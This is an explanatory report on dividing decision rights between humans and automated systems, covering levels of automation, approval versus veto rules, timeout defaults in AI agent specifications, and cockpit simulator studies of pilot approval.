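# Allocating decision rights between humans and automated systems: options, veto windows, information and deadlines

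## What an allocation of decision rights specifies

A decision right is the power to choose, approve, block or carry out a given action. Wherever people work alongside automated systems, somebody has to divide these rights between them. An airliner's designers decide when the flight computer may move the controls without the pilot, and a bank decides whether a program may stop a customer's payment on its own. Engineers and psychologists have studied the problem since the 1950s under the names "function allocation" and "levels of automation". Lawyers and management scholars began studying it later, as software spread into offices and courts.

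Early work divided jobs between people and machines by aptitude. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each does better, and textbooks still print similar lists. Thomas Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* lists people as better at inductive reasoning and judgement, and machines as better at deductive reasoning and responding quickly to control signals. Such a list assigns each job entirely to one or the other. Many working arrangements instead split a single decision between them, and a description of the split has to cover timing and information as well as aptitude.

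### One payment, one change at a time

At 16:40 a bank customer orders a transfer of €4,000 to an account she has never paid before. A fraud-detection program gives the transfer a high risk score, and an analyst is on duty. At 17:00 the bank sends the day's last batch of payments, and money that leaves with the batch is very hard to recover. The bank has to decide whether to block the transfer. Five fields and a default rule describe how it has divided that decision between the analyst and the program.

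The field *actor type* records who holds each of four roles: proposing an action, choosing it, approving it and executing it. Each role may be held by a human, a machine or a combination of the two. Suppose the program proposes a block, the analyst chooses, and the program then executes. If the bank changes only the last role, so that the analyst has to stop the payment by hand, her judgement doesn't change, but each block now takes her two minutes, and she will probably make fewer of them when she is busy.

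The *option set* is the list of alternatives presented to whoever chooses. The program might show the analyst everything the bank could do (release the transfer, hold it overnight, block it, call the customer, or freeze the account), only "hold" and "block", or only "block". If it shows only "block", she can still refuse, but she would have to think for herself of alternatives such as calling the customer.

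So far, nothing happens to the transfer until the analyst acts. This is an approval rule, under which an action happens only if a human says yes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call it management by consent. The bank could instead adopt a veto rule, which they call management by exception, so that the program blocks the transfer unless a human says no. A veto rule needs a *veto window*, the limited time in which a human can stop the action. Ten minutes would let the analyst call the customer, while ten seconds might only be enough to read the alert.

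*Notice* is the information the bank owes a human before, during or after the action. The analyst might see only a risk score, or also that the phone is new and that the payee opened the account last week. She might learn of the block beforehand or read about it in the next day's log. The bank may also owe notice to someone who has no say in the decision. Here that is the customer, who would otherwise learn of the block from her landlord when the payment didn't arrive.

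The *decision deadline* is the moment after which a choice can no longer affect the outcome, in this case the 17:00 batch. The bank chooses the length of its veto window but has much less control over the deadline. If the window closes at 17:05, the money has gone before the block takes effect. The analyst's time budget compares the time she needs to notice the alert, understand it, decide and act with the time she has. If she needs six minutes and the alert reaches her at 16:56, she has only four, so she can't use the decision right she formally holds.

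Finally, an allocation specifies the *default on silence*, which is what the system does when the human has not answered in time. If the analyst is on another call at 16:59, the program lets the transfer go out under the approval rule and blocks it under the veto rule. The bank can also choose another default, such as holding the transfer overnight or passing the alert to a second analyst. The best default depends on how much harm a wrong block and a missed fraud would each cause.

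A description of an allocation has to name the action first, because the same rule can require approval for one action and allow a veto over another. If a system needs an analyst's approval to block a transfer, the transfer goes out unless the analyst stops it, so the analyst also has a veto over paying. The default on silence is a useful check because it is the same under either description.

### The ten levels

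The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms. An operator might guide a vehicle's arm by hand for one movement and let a computer run a stored routine for the next, so the system was neither fully automated nor fully manual. According to Sheridan's textbook, he and Verplank introduced the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

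Most later writers use the shorter wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, reprints that wording. The table paraphrases it, and the right-hand column shows which field changes at each step.

| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level before |
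|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action | (starting point) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Actor type: the computer now proposes |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Option set |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Option set |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Actor type: the computer now executes, under an approval rule |
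| 6 | Gives the human a restricted time to veto, then acts | A veto rule replaces the approval rule; a veto window appears and the default on silence flips |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The veto window disappears; notice comes afterwards |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | Notice |
| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer so decides | Notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Notice ends, and with it the human's last part |

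The levels are numbered as a single sequence, but they vary different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many alternatives the analyst sees, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if she doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 in what she is told afterwards. A bank could set these things independently. Its program might show the analyst three options and carry out whichever she picks, but no level describes this arrangement because level 5 assumes a single suggestion. Two banks might both be at level 6 even though one gives the analyst ten minutes to veto an action and the other gives her ten seconds. The scale also leaves out the decision deadline.

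Endsley and Kiris published a shorter scale in 1995, which Gawron also summarises. Its five steps are no automation, decision support, "consensual" artificial intelligence (the system decides, and acts once the human agrees), "monitored" artificial intelligence (the human can only veto) and full automation. The scale covers approval and veto but leaves out the grades of notice.

The 2000 version also dropped the separate columns for the human's and the computer's functions in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table. It has one line per level, with the computer as the grammatical subject. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, carries a revised version of the 1978 scale in which the human still *asks* the computer to suggest options at level 2. The 2000 wording, "offers a complete set of alternatives," leaves open whether the analyst opened the case and asked for help or an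 alert interrupted her while she was busy with another customer. These two situations put quite different demands on her attention.

Endsley and Kaber started from the division of labour in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Each of their levels allocates a task's functions between human and computer differently, so the main variable is whether a human or a computer performs each function.

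### Four stages, and many tasks inside them

In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers can automate four classes of function, each to its own degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The ten levels in their shortened table apply to selecting decisions and actions. For the other three classes, they used a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic.

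The bank's system might therefore have a profile, with a level of automation for each stage, instead of a single level. The program gathers data on the phone and the payee and computes the risk score without help. It leaves the selection to the analyst, then stops the payment by itself once she has agreed. Everything the analyst knows about the transfer has passed through the two stages that the program runs alone, so her choice is limited by the information they provide. Someone who looked only at the selection stage would miss this dependence and call the design cautious.

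Parasuraman and colleagues propose that the designer choose a level for each stage by considering first how it affects human performance, then how reliable the automation is and what negative consequences the resulting decisions and actions could have.

Even four stages are coarse. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argued that Sheridan's levels describe an authority relationship and contain little about which task anyone is doing. The four stages, in his view, are rough bundles of tasks that a designer could split much further. He proposed seven grades of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate:

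- Full: the subordinate decides and acts with no further contact.
- Inform: the same, with a duty to report.
- Override: the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in.
- Approval: the subordinate plans, and acts only after a yes.
- Recommend: the subordinate proposes a course, and the supervisor settles both the course and who carries it out.
- Monitor: the supervisor plans and acts, and the subordinate offers criticism.
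- None: the supervisor keeps the task.

Override is a veto rule, and Miller allowed for an agreed lag period in which the subordinate waits for an objection. He also warned that there is no guarantee that a human can intervene in time, or that an intervention will leave the system stable. The ladder does not account for either risk.

Miller's example is an aircraft that has to fly past a target and photograph it. The automation might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture. One mission then contains several allocations, and assigning a single level to the whole system would hide the differences between them. He also counted resources as part of authority. An assistant who may spend $5,000 on a company's credit has more autonomy than one who must refer anything over $100. A description of the bank's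 allocation should therefore state any limit, because a right to block transfers of up to €5,000 differs from a right to block any transfer.

### The dispute over levels

By the late 2010s the levels had many supporters and many opponents. A special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* opened with a paper by David Kaber on the framework's weaknesses and collected responses to it. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* introduced the special issue to engineers.

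Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich objected in 2017 that a level describes one momentary act of the machine and leaves out the interaction around it. If the analyst vetoes a block at 16:50, the level doesn't specify whether the program may flag the same transfer again at 16:52 with new evidence, whether she can ask it to watch the payee's account and report back, or whether it should point out that she has vetoed nineteen of the last twenty alerts. Two banks at level 6 could differ on all three. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already pointed out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the existing approaches to team-like cooperation between people and machines all used levels, both to measure the machine and to divide tasks. They wanted designers to start from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part.

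Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, made a more practical criticism in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They cited a 2013 report on how airlines manage automated flight. Several airlines had begun with explicit levels of automation in a simple hierarchy. With experience, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots select the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle independently and in different combinations. Those airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

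The other case comes from oil drilling. At a workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield-services company Schlumberger, went through two published sets of levels that his technical section had been reviewing over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

Kaber conceded much of the criticism but still defended the levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that the levels are handy, that the field has nothing better to offer designers, and that researchers should refine them before discarding them. He cited the car industry, where the engineering society SAE had adopted its own levels of driving automation. In his later slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), he called for descriptive accounts of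 how people respond to each level, to help develop more detailed frameworks.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that sixty-five years of imprecise predictions point to a faulty concept, which more detail will not fix. They noted that SAE's levels exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in driving. They also doubted the experiments behind the levels, most of which used students as subjects.

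Other defenders made narrower claims. Wickens, a co-author of the 2000 paper, held in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that both simplifying and elaborating the underlying trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about using the model in design. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, kept the level of autonomy as one design choice among several, including which function to automate and when, and allowed the level for a given task to shift as needs change. In his reply, Sheridan made the most modest claim, that the original paper was never intended to give guidance on design.

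Much of this dispute is about whether knowing a system's level tells a designer how well people will perform with it. A plain description does not have to predict this. The complaint from the airlines is mainly about rank order, and separate fields avoid it because nobody has to decide whether a ten-second veto over one option is "more automated" than approval over three. The objection of Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich is harder to answer, because five fields and a default also describe only one decision at one moment. An exchange that goes back and forth between an analyst and a program needs a series of such descriptions, one for each decision, and even the series will leave out part of the exchange.

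### Who may decide, who may only correct, and who draws up the list

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes a task shared by a human and an AI system along eight dimensions, including how well defined the task is, how much auditing it needs and who has decision-making authority. It sets out twenty arrangements for authority. In ten, the AI holds the decision rights and the human contributes; the other ten are the same arrangements with the roles reversed. Nearly all the schemes described so far instead start their scale with a human in charge and measure how far the machine has taken over.

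The half with the roles reversed includes some unfamiliar entries. Under AI veto power, the analyst decides to release the transfer and the program may stop her. Under AI approval, her decision takes effect only once a model approves it. Miller's terms "supervisor" and "subordinate" allowed for these cases, since he never stipulated which was the human, but Doshi and Moore spell them out. An allocation therefore has to specify the actor type for the approving role as well as the proposing one.

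Human approval is automation level 4 in Doshi and Moore but level 5 in the older scale by Parasuraman and colleagues. Human veto is level 5 and level 6, respectively. A contract or policy that specifies "level 5" could therefore mean either approval or veto. If nobody answers, the system acts under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. Neither scheme specifies how long the human has to veto.

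Doshi and Moore's audit dimension also makes the idea of notice more precise by separating knowledge of the output from knowledge of the process behind it. Someone who asks an AI system for the code of an economic model may receive a program that runs without errors and still need to see which assumptions went into it. Similarly, the analyst may need to know the reasons for a score as well as the score itself, even when the score looks correct.

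*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of the step from approval to veto. It defines the common phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the human's causal role rather than by a spatial picture. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the human can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. On the ten-level scale, the change from one role to the other falls between levels 5 and 6, although the numbering makes it look like any other step.

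Their test is whether the action still happens without the analyst, which is what the default on silence specifies in this report's terms. Their distinction also depends on how one defines the process, the same problem that arises in naming the action. If the analyst must approve each block, then without the analyst no blocks happen and payments go through, so the analyst is a gate for blocks and a switch for payments.

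Baum and Laux then sort correction by its timing:

- Synchronous correction can reach the individual output before it takes effect. A nightly review counts as synchronous if the bank releases nothing until the review is over, because elapsed time is beside the point.
- Asynchronous correction comes afterwards and can change only later decisions, as when a manager reads the week's log and adjusts the program.
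- Anticipatory correction sets limits in advance. Their example is a car's emergency braking, too fast for any driver to veto, where a person may still be able to adjust the thresholds that trigger it.

The decision deadline separates synchronous from asynchronous correction. The bank may still learn from a veto that arrives after the deadline, but it comes too late to help this customer.

Someone who must click "approve" on every case is a gate, but Baum and Laux deny that this person provides oversight if they click without thinking. They also raise a problem that no list of fields will reveal. A clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for a long time may have learned to see danger the way the system does, and may judge the same way when deciding whether to override it. The clinician would then still have a veto, but would not be using it independently of the system.

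The option set matters more than its place near the bottom of the ladder suggests. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle the outcome if its members agree. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human control: fewer humans hold decision-making roles, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. They call the third agenda control.

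Suppose three analysts at the bank decide on large transfers by majority vote. Any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all human. If the bank gives one analyst's vote to the program, two of the three coalitions include a machine. Suppose instead that the analysts keep their votes but the program draws up the options, listing "block" and "hold" and leaving out "release". The analysts then cannot release a transfer even if they all agree, although a count of votes would show humans in full control. On the ten-level scale, a program that narrows the alternatives to a few is at level 3, among the mildest forms of automation.

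To track such shifts, Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In their model, the erosion ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. As stated, that condition would also fit a human autocrat, so institutions need to consider who belongs to the coalition as well as how many minimal coalitions remain. The model defines what to measure, but finding out how far any real institution has moved requires empirical work. The main practical lesson for describing a single decision is that the description should record who drew up the options.

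### The allocation record

An allocation record describes one decision in these terms. It begins with the action, because the difference between approval and veto depends on the action. An entry can be "none" or "nobody decided".

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Action | The action in question, the system it belongs to, and any limit on its size or scope |
| Actor type | Human, machine or combination, for each role: proposing, choosing, approving, executing |
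| Option set | The alternatives before whoever chooses, and who drew them up |
| Veto window | Approval rule or veto rule; under a veto rule, how long the window lasts and what starts the clock |
| Notice | What the human learns, and whether before, during or after the action |
| Decision deadline | The moment after which a choice cannot affect the outcome, and what fixes that moment |
| Default on silence | What the system does when the human has not answered in time |

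## How to choose between approval, a veto window and automatic action

Before a bank gives its analyst a veto, it has to check her time budget. The veto is usable only if two conditions hold:

- The window is at least as long as she needs to notice the alert, understand it, decide and act.
- The window closes no later than the decision deadline minus the time the machine needs to execute.

Suppose again that the analyst needs six minutes and the program needs one minute to execute a block before the 17:00 batch. The veto window must close by 16:59, so it must open by 16:53. If the alert comes at 16:55, no window can give the analyst enough time. The bank must then let the program either act alone or do nothing, unless the bank can move the deadline, for instance by holding the payment for the next day's batch.

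Six minutes is only her typical response time. If half of her answers take longer, a six-minute window is too short half the time, and more often when she is at lunch or busy with another alert. The bank needs to know the share of cases in which she answers before the window closes. A longer window raises that share but delays the action.

The situation can also change during the review. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured this in self-adaptive software, which adjusts its own settings as it runs, with a language model as the reviewer. Across five test environments, 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals had expired without a freshness check, compared with 0 to 1.8% with one. *Right to History* (2026), a design for a control layer around AI agents, repeats the permission checks after an action is approved, since permissions may have changed during the wait.

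### A small model of silence

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose the bank holds every large transfer to a new payee, and a program proposes releasing the ones that look legitimate. The action is now releasing a transfer, so a wrong action lets a fraud through.

- *p* is the chance that a proposed release is wrong.
- *L* is the cost of a wrong release.
- *M* is the cost of failing to make a right one, here another night's delay for an honest customer.
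- *r* is the chance that the analyst answers in time.
- *d* is the chance that she catches a wrong release, if she answers.
- *f* is the chance that she rejects a right release, if she answers.

Under a veto rule, a wrong release goes through unless she both answers and catches it, which has probability 1 − rd. A right release fails only if she answers and mistakenly rejects it, which has probability rf. The expected cost per proposal is

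pL(1 − rd) + (1 − p)Mrf.

Under an approval rule, a wrong release goes through only if she answers and misses the fraud, with probability r(1 − d). A right release fails if she doesn't answer, or if she answers and rejects it. The expected cost is

pLr(1 − d) + (1 − p)M(1 − r + rf).

Subtracting the veto cost from the approval cost leaves

(1 − r)((1 − p)M − pL).

The terms in d and f cancel because the outcome is the same under both rules when the analyst answers. With equal attention, the rules therefore differ only when nobody answers. In that case, the expected loss is pL under the veto rule and (1 − p)M under the approval rule, so approval has the lower expected loss when pL is greater than (1 − p)M.

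In this example, p = 0.02, M = 1, r = 0.6, d = 0.7 and f = 0.05. If a night's delay costs the bank €40 in complaints and phone calls, then L = 100 represents a €4,000 transfer that the bank never recovers, and L = 10 represents one of €400. The table also includes automatic release and no release at all, two rules that don't involve the analyst.

| Rule | Expected cost per proposal | L = 10 | L = 100 |
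|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | pL | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Veto rule | pL(1 − rd) + (1 − p)Mrf | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Approval rule | pLr(1 − d) + (1 − p)M(1 − r + rf) | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| No release | (1 − p)M | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Approval costs the least for the €4,000 transfer, but for the €400 transfer it costs three times as much as the veto rule. The two rules cost the same at L = 49 (€1,960). Below L = 3.5 (€140), automatic release costs the least, because the analyst's mistaken rejections cost more than the frauds she stops. Above about L = 155 (€6,200), the bank does best to release no transfers under this procedure, since she misses three frauds in ten. How often she answers (r) affects how much the bank loses by picking the wrong rule, but none of these boundaries.

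The boundary between veto and approval depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. If the program is wrong in 1% of cases instead of 2%, the boundary moves from 49 to 99, and the choice hardly matters for the €4,000 transfer. A trial of a hundred releases would be too small to distinguish the two error rates reliably.

An earlier theory covers the special case in which the human always answers. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much of an outcome a human causes when working with an automated system. Their measure is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the action taken, Y is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's classification is known. It is zero if the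 operator always follows the machine and one if her choices are unrelated to its classification.

Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. In one version the operator has to authorise each engagement, and in the other the engagement proceeds unless she aborts it. They found the same share of responsibility for both versions because their model ignores time. This corresponds to r = 1, where the two rules no longer differ.

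They also found that a human who makes the final decision may contribute very little. In their main numerical example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is at telling targets from other objects. This assumes a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and weighs errors as its designers do. Such an operator should mostly follow the machine. If she and the designers weigh errors very differently, she relies on it less, and her share can reach 40–50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive as she is. The share measures her influence rather than the quality of her decisions, so an operator who tossed a coin for every object would score 100%.

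### When attention runs short

The cost model assumes that L and M are known, considers each proposal separately, and lets the analyst answer only yes or no. It also leaves out the cost of her time. For the €400 transfer, the veto rule saves about €2.20 per proposal compared with automatic release. She reviews six proposals in ten, so each six-minute review saves about €3.60. The bank should release these transfers automatically if an hour of her time costs more than €36.

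The most important assumption is that d and r stay the same whichever rule the bank picks and however many alerts it sends. An approval rule might well raise r, since the work stops until somebody answers. For the €400 transfer, approval becomes the cheaper rule if it raises the answer rate to 96% while the veto rule stays at 60%. Approval could also lower d if saying yes becomes a habit. For the €4,000 transfer, it loses its advantage if the analyst catches fewer than 36% of frauds under that rule and still catches 70% under the veto rule. People often review poorly under either rule, and repeated prompts reduce their attention, so the bank would have to measure both d and r.

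Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, dropped the assumption that accuracy is independent of workload. In their model, a machine examines a batch of cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a human, who becomes less accurate as the number of referrals grows. For each case, the machine computes a referral index, which is the expected loss if it decides the case itself minus the expected loss if the human decides it at a given workload. For a workload of seven, it picks the seven cases with the highest indices and adds those indices up. It does the same for every other workload it may assign, then chooses the one with the largest total. It compares workloads because referring another doubtful case may improve that decision but makes the human a little less accurate on all the others. Kaza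 and colleagues proved that this procedure is optimal within their model.

They then tested it on people at a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes per round to classify moving objects as hostile or non-hostile using a decision tree. Used correctly, the tree identified 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. The machine used a cruder tree, with rates of 81% and 18%. The first experiment measured accuracy at workloads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects, and 18 of its 28 participants gave valid data. In the second, 14 of 15 participants gave valid data, and each person completed 24 rounds. Half the rounds used the optimal policy and half used a "blind" policy, which always referred seven objects chosen at random from a batch of thirty. The loss from errors was lower under the optimal policy, by far more than chance would explain (paired t-test, t = 25.61).

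Both policies used the measured effect of workload, so the gain came from choosing which objects to refer. The experiment doesn't show how much a designer would lose by ignoring workload. The researchers also excluded participants who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed the people whom the workload affected most. In their computer simulations, a third policy chose cases by the index but kept the workload constant, and it did almost as well as the optimal policy. A bank might therefore lose little by giving its analyst a constant workload.

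When a round of the experiment ended, the software classified the leftover objects at random, so the default on silence was a coin toss. Kaza and colleagues compared the measured error rates with a simple simulation in which a person needs twelve seconds per object, finishes ten in two minutes, and leaves the rest to the coin toss. The rates agreed to within 0.1. Much of the apparent decline in accuracy was therefore due to a shortage of time. In the cost model's terms, a higher workload lowered r more than d.

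In other settings, people's judgement may worsen as they review more decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studied a guard program that refers an AI agent's risky actions to a human reviewer. Each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the more the guard refers, the less reliable the reviewer becomes. Safety was highest when the guard referred only some of the actions.

Neither study covers several programs that need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information and share one human, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can search the records, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Answering one agent delays the others, and the paper shows that no policy that scores each agent separately is optimal.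 An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can do that work while it waits.

Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Over 864 synthetic cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cut costs by 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes the human always answers correctly, so it accounts for lateness but not mistakes. It does show why the bank can't treat r as a fixed trait of its analyst, because r will drop when a second program starts sending her questions.

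Designers can also make waiting for approval less disruptive. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a request for approval suspends only that action, and the agent continues with other tasks until the answer arrives. This lowers M, which makes approval worthwhile for less dangerous actions too.

### Timeout rules for AI agents

Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, have to specify in code what happens when a person doesn't respond. Their specifications from 2026 differ on what this default should be.

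*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they run, sets the strictest rules on timeouts. It distinguishes actions awaiting a human's approval from actions deferred because the system lacks the context to judge them. AARM recommends denying an action if its approval request times out. When a deferred action times out, the default must be denial, and the system must not let the action proceed. AARM also requires a limit on how many deferred actions a session can accumulate, after which the system denies further ones.

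*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats a request left unanswered for a fixed time as denied, and attributes the denial to no individual. In *Right to History*, if the operator has configured a timeout, its expiry counts as a rejection. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) reports 200 trials of a prototype control layer with a timeout or an emergency stop, and all of them ended in denial or deferral. Those trials show that the software can keep to such a default, but they don't measure the downsides of the denials.

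Other designs let the organisation choose what happens when nobody responds in time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), the organisation can configure a timeout to terminate the action or keep it on hold. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each human task a deadline and, once it passes, applies the safe default set in the organisation's policy. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an expired deferral triggers a fresh evaluation, which often pauses the action or escalates it. The organisation then still needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds at the next stage.

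Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, objects to automatic denial because a timeout "answers for the person". A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tools and asks for permissions. Joshi argues that a running harness should never answer its own approval request, and suggests that it wait indefinitely, perhaps with one reminder. Four of the five harnesses whose behaviour he recorded on this point do wait indefinitely, though he did not note versions or dates. He makes an exception for unattended work started by a schedule or another program, where the harness should refuse at once. In the cost model, r is zero in that case, so waiting gains nothing.

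Denial and waiting are both forms of the approval rule, because both require a yes before the action happens. After a denial the agent can try something else, while an unlimited wait may stall the rest of the task all night but allows a late yes. A bank with a 17:00 deadline gains little from an unlimited wait, since an approval at 17:20 is too late for the day's batch. A programmer who has left an agent tidying files may not mind answering the question in the morning.

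The cost model supports denial by default only where a wrong action is much worse than a missed one. Errico's example is an agent that asks to replace a system's passwords and keys outside the usual maintenance hours. Denial is the safe default if the agent is mistaken or an attacker controls it, but if somebody has just stolen the old keys, denial leaves those keys working. A specification that fixes one default for every deferred action can't allow for such differences, while one that leaves the default to the organisation relies on somebody there having considered how harmful a missed action would be.

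Designers also disagree about which actions need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers: safe, reversible actions run automatically, recoverable ones run with a notice and a chance to undo them, and irreversible or high-stakes ones wait for approval. It puts sending an email in the middle tier, but Errico lists a sent email among the effects that nobody can undo. An undo button gives the human a veto only if the program delays sending, and the time budget then applies to the length of the delay.

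### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Managers rarely have figures for p, L or d. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, offers a coarser method based on ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how clearly the data determine the answer, and risk is how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

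| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, with a human owner watching for patterns | Sorting customers into audiences for marketing |
| Consequential | Low | High | Manage: set limits in advance, and have humans handle exceptions | Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable: let people experiment and revise the results | Drafting ideas for campaigns |
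| Strategic | High | High | Lead: humans decide, with AI analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

Risk corresponds roughly to L, and ambiguity partly to p. This makes the advice on consequential decisions easier to accept, because a high cost of error doesn't by itself justify asking a human each time. If clear rules and good data reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, with L = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, automatic action costs 0.01 per proposal, a veto rule 0.04 and an approval rule 0.43.

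However, the matrix leaves out M and the deadline. Two decisions in the same cell may need different rules if one can wait a week and the other only a minute. One NZ uses network agents for tasks that include coping with power outages. It has gradually let them carry out more steps without a human, although the matrix classes the decision as human-led. Having little time to act during an outage would be one reason to do this, but the briefing doesn't give the company's reasons.

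The matrix draws on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. MIT CISR doesn't compare results between companies that allocate decisions this way and companies that don't, so the main evidence for the matrix is that these executives found such distinctions useful. One NZ's leaders decided that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that rule to decide which customer interactions to automate and which to give to a human. The rule is unworkable if taken literally, because it makes L infinite for any action involving a price, and then approval by a human who catches seven errors in ten would be unacceptable too.

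## Simulator experiments on approval, veto and the number of options

The cost model for approval and veto depends on how often a human answers in time and how often she catches a wrong action when she does. Both rates have to be observed, and researchers have looked for evidence on them in simulators, mostly with pilots, air traffic controllers and people supervising drones.

### Approval in the cockpit

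In the late 1990s, aviation engineers were planning to send air traffic control's instructions to aircraft as data instead of speech. Under an approval rule, a flight computer could then load an instruction by itself and ask the pilot to accept it. Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, and Nadine Sarter, a human-factors researcher, studied whether pilots wanted such a rule and whether it worked.

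The research began with a survey of 206 airline pilots, published in 1998. The pilots strongly preferred approval to a veto rule or full automation, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards a veto rule when time pressure or workload was high and when the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them, and many found it too easy or too hard to override, or both.

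Part of this shift fits the cost model, in which less serious errors strengthen the case for a veto. Workload alone doesn't change which rule is better in that model, but busy pilots may have considered the effort of answering, which the model leaves out.

A survey can't show how well pilots review the actions they approve, so Olson and Sarter also ran a simulator study. As Olson and Sarter (2001) report in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that controllers issue to aircraft. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot had to notice in order to refuse the machine's proposal or step in. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, had already sorted such conflicts into types:

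- Inappropriate goal: the clearance clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight.
- Impossible goal: the clearance doesn't fit the aircraft's current state, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above it.
- Implementation: the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the machine go ahead, especially under time pressure. They detected implementation conflicts least well and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

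Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions on the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But when the change is only to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to follow them. Pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from a general scan of the instruments and mostly check the readings that would confirm what they expect.

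Pilots can miss information even when it is available to them. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page they needed to detect an error still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, automatic loading of clearances also made pilots less aware of their aircraft's current state. They did not have to read an altitude in order to enter it, and were less likely to notice when an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tried to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

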